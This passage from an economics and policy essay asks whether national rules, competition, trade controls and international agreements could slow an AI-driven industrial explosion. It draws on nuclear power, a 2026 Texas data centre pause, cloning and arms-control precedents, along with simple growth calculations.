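Nuclear power is the clearest case of rules and costs holding back a technology that works. American utilities cancelled about 120 of the roughly 250 reactors they had ordered, and Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9% now. Each country made its own decision, without a worldwide ban, and rising costs often contributed as much as any law.

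The same thing could happen to an automated economy. Forethought's summary of an interview with Binder describes his annual doubling as holding even under "heavy regulation". Whether it would depends on what the rules made more expensive. Growth would stay fast if only robots and computing cost ten times as much, but rules that raised the cost of everything would slow it more. As a rough approximation,

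growth rate = output per unit of capital − wear

If capital wears out at 8% a year, Binder's maximum growth rate of 0.79 a year means that each unit of capital produces 0.87 units a year. Suppose rules tripled the capital needed for every mine, factory and power station. The cost of American reactors at least tripled in about fifteen years. Growth would then fall to about 0.21 a year (0.87/3 − 0.08), before counting construction delays. If people also consumed half of the output left after replacing worn-out capital, growth would be about 0.10 a year, only three to four times today's rate.

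But countries could give up nuclear power without losing much, because they could burn coal and gas instead. An economy that gave up automation would have no comparable substitute. Some countries also built reactors anyway. France came to get about 70% of its electricity from them, and China is now building more than any other country.

### The Texas data centre pause

Texas offers a recent test of how well one government can hold back a profitable industry. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to audit every data centre that wanted to join the state's main power grid, and to connect no more until the audit was finished. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) reports that the audit covers each project's power and water use, financing, ownership and effects on its neighbours.

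Large electricity users in Texas had asked for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. The state's record demand, set that July, was 91 gigawatts, according to Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*. ERCOT, which runs the grid, postponed its first group study of these requests and stopped approving the start-up of data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September, Governor Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres.

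The grid order had large gaps. About 50 Texas counties lie outside ERCOT's region, and the order might not cover a data centre that generates all its own power on site, as National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) pointed out two days later. Lawyers quickly advised companies in a hurry to consider doing without an ERCOT connection, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections And The ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026).

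Building continued during the pause. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, finds that the projects going up have customers and their own power. Chevron, for example, is building a power plant for Microsoft without a grid connection. Epoch AI estimates that the last two of eight buildings at a huge campus in Abilene came online around 1 November, midway through the pause, though their operator, Oracle, has not confirmed this.

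Some construction permits for data centres also kept going through during the permit pause. Two campaign groups noticed this in October, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The agency then suspended those permits, shut down its electronic filing system and made companies apply on paper.

On 3 November Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep data centres on hold until the legislature passed stricter laws. Thirteen days later, before ERCOT had published any findings, the environmental agency began issuing permits again. One of the first appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

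The grid pause has lasted longer than the eight-week permit pause. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted it, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and Hinojosa takes office in January.

The pause also stopped less than the full 474 gigawatts. In September ERCOT conditionally put 204 projects, totalling 66 gigawatts, in its top tier. It excluded 373 others, totalling 302 gigawatts, from the study. The head of the state's utility commission had already said that much of the demand would never arrive.

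Binder argues that if one American state's rules keep robots out, the factories will move to a neighbouring state. The gas generators fit that argument, because companies found a way round the rule within months. But other places have also imposed restrictions. New York began a year-long halt in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections as ERCOT Queue Tops 1,800*. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centres than almost anywhere else, voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. So far, opposition has spread at least as visibly as the industry has moved to escape it.

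An industrial explosion would test this opposition much harder. Americans use energy at a rate of about 3 terawatts, so doubling that would mean adding more than six times the Texas queue. Far more people would live near new power stations, mines or factories, and far more money would depend on building them.

### What a country loses by holding back alone

National rules would have to survive competition from countries without them. In Binder's example of two equal countries, the one that reinvests everything grows at 0.80 a year and the one that reinvests half grows at 0.40. After t years their outputs differ by a factor of

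e^(0.80t) ÷ e^(0.40t) = e^(0.40t)

After two years the first country has grown 4.95-fold (e^1.6) and the second 2.23-fold (e^0.8), so the first produces 2.2 times as much as the second. After five years it produces 7.4 times as much, and after ten years 55 times.

A small country could overtake much larger ones in the same way. The table shows how long a country growing at 0.80 a year would take to match the combined output of the rest of the world.

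| Starting share of world output | Years, if others grow at 3% a year | Years, if others reinvest half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| 1% | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| 0.1% | 9.0 | 17.3 |

These calculations apply to economies that are already fully automated and have the fastest-growing mix of industries. Today's American economy would first need about 4.3 years to double its energy output, so a country that held back for those years would face a rival about twice its size. If the rival could grow at 0.80 a year from the first day, it would be about 30 times as large. Governments would therefore have several years to respond, though a country that responded late would have to go through the slow transition itself.

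The argument applies most strongly to the United States and China, which are large, wary of each other and able to make much of what an automated economy needs. It is weaker for a country that has reliable allies or doesn't mind being relatively poor. Many countries already accept producing a small fraction of what their neighbours produce.

### Trade, chips and military threats

Few countries could race ahead without the cooperation of others. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* points out that when countries trade, the size of the whole trading bloc is what matters. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so other countries could together outgrow it if they had the same AI and traded freely. Forethought concludes that the leading country could still outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it tried hard to.

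This analysis assumes that growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, which gives the biggest bloc an advantage. At Binder's constant growth rate, size brings no advantage, but trade would still matter because no country makes everything it needs. The Netherlands, for example, has never let ASML ship China the machines that print the most advanced chips, and China could withhold robots and magnets in return. A determined country could eventually make what it can't import, or use older chips, so such controls would delay growth but not prevent it.

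Rivals could also threaten force. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the LessWrong version of the essay, thinks that even a small country with a long enough lead in AI could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong blockade. A country that was visibly about to become the strongest in the world would find those conditions hard to meet. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007 because it feared what those countries might build. Power stations and chip plants are large, fixed and hard to defend.

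A country with nuclear weapons could probably deter such attacks, so threats would restrain small countries much more than the United States or China. Threats might also backfire, because a government that feared an attack would have another reason to build up its industry.

### An agreement that lasts

Binder doubts that a lasting agreement among all countries to hold back could work, though it would remove the fear of falling behind. Even if the United States and China both stopped, he argues, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI. He concludes that the temptation would never fade and some country would give in.

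The strength of this argument depends on how independently countries decide. If ten countries could start an industrial explosion, and each independently had a 1% chance of doing so every year, at least one would probably start within seven years. But countries watch and pressure one another, so their chances are not independent. The countries most likely to break an agreement would face the most scrutiny.

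Human cloning shows that restraint can last. In 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then banned the cloning of people, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. There has never been a binding worldwide ban, and the United Nations declaration on human cloning, adopted in 2005, has no legal force. In 2018 a Chinese scientist broke a similar taboo by creating gene-edited babies. China imprisoned him, and other countries did not rush to follow his example.

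Cloning is an easy case, however, because a country gains no wealth or military power from it. Biological weapons are closer to automated industry because they offer military power. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned them, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspections, and other governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from defectors.

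Nuclear weapons are a more encouraging precedent. Only nine countries have them, although many more could build them. This restraint has depended on inspections, allies' promises of protection, and sometimes force. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. A similar bargain over automation would leave the United States and China free to expand, so it would not prevent an industrial explosion.

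An industrial explosion would be much harder to hide than a biological weapons programme. A country whose energy use doubled every year would soon need power stations, mines and factories that satellites could see. According to the table, a country with 1% of the world's output would need six years to match everyone else, plus several years for the transition. Yearly inspections would probably detect such growth in time.

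Agreeing on what to forbid would be harder. Factories already use millions of industrial robots, and no government is likely to give them up. A limit on robots would need a definition that covered wheeled machines and self-driving excavators as well as humanoids. A limit on energy use or chip production would be easier to check, but poorer countries would object to a cap that kept them poor. Even if inspectors found a violation, they might be unable to stop it, especially if the violator had nuclear weapons.

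So an agreement would have to include both the United States and China, allow inspections and impose serious penalties for violations. It would also have to survive every change of government for decades, while the machines its members had given up became cheaper and more capable.

### Would authoritarian states have an advantage?

In their Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. If so, an authoritarian state could achieve industrial dominance even if another country developed human-level AI first.

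A state like China can take land, overrule local objections and hold down consumption more easily than a democracy can. In Texas, for example, the governor had promoted data centres, then paused them as opposition grew, and still lost to a candidate who promised a longer pause. China also invests about 40% of its output, roughly twice the American share. By itself, higher investment would give it only a modest lead at first. In Binder's transition model with half-year delays, investing 50% of output instead of 30% makes energy output double one year earlier.

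The UnPopulist's *No, Autocracies Don't Make Economies Great* disputes the idea that autocracies grow faster because they accumulate capital. It cites the economist William Easterly, who argues that if capital explained most differences in growth, poor countries with little capital would earn high returns on it and outgrow rich ones. This is good evidence about today's economy, where a shortage of skilled workers soon limits what extra machines can add, but much weaker evidence about an economy that could manufacture its workers, because capital would then be the main source of growth. Even in that economy, a government that punished people for reporting bad news might build the wrong factories.

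Democracies can also mobilise when they feel threatened, as the United States did in the Second World War. But voters might lose their influence. Binder warns that full automation would end governments' long dependence on their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. Even if voters could slow the first factories, they might find it much harder to restrain a fully automated economy.

### Calls to slow AI development

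In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among those companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself. These proposals concern how fast companies develop more capable AI, and would not limit how many robots or factories anyone could build with it.

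Some people who want to slow AI research would like AI to spread faster. A speaker in the podcast episode *Buying Into the Singularity* recommends both international cooperation to buy time and "diffusing AI broadly throughout society". The speaker argues that most of the important risks come from AI improving itself inside companies, so the public's access to AI should not fall far behind the companies'.

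Slower research would postpone human-level AI and any industrial explosion that followed, but it would not prevent an explosion once the AI arrived. It could shorten the transition, because robot makers would have more time to build factories beforehand. Calls for slower research could also affect industry if they led countries to inspect one another's AI projects, since those countries would then have some of the trust and methods they needed to inspect factories later.

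### From possible to likely

Grilo's objection that Binder shows only what is possible applies most strongly to these political choices. Binder's prediction that some country would allow an industrial explosion rests on a few paragraphs about competition, with one worked example. Davidson and Hadshar expect huge incentives to expand, but they leave more room for choice, saying that no stage is inevitable because people may choose not to pursue it.

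Predictions that AI will transform the world can also affect whether it does. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that believing in the transformation creates pressure to get there first. For example, *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, predicts that within a decade at most, the economies of the leading countries would far outstrip the rest. A government that believed this would have a strong reason to race, and its rivals would then have a reason to race too.

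Each government would lose much less by holding back if it expected the others to hold back too and could check that they did. The growth calculations are the same whether governments expect others to hold back or to go ahead, so they can't show which of the two governments would expect.
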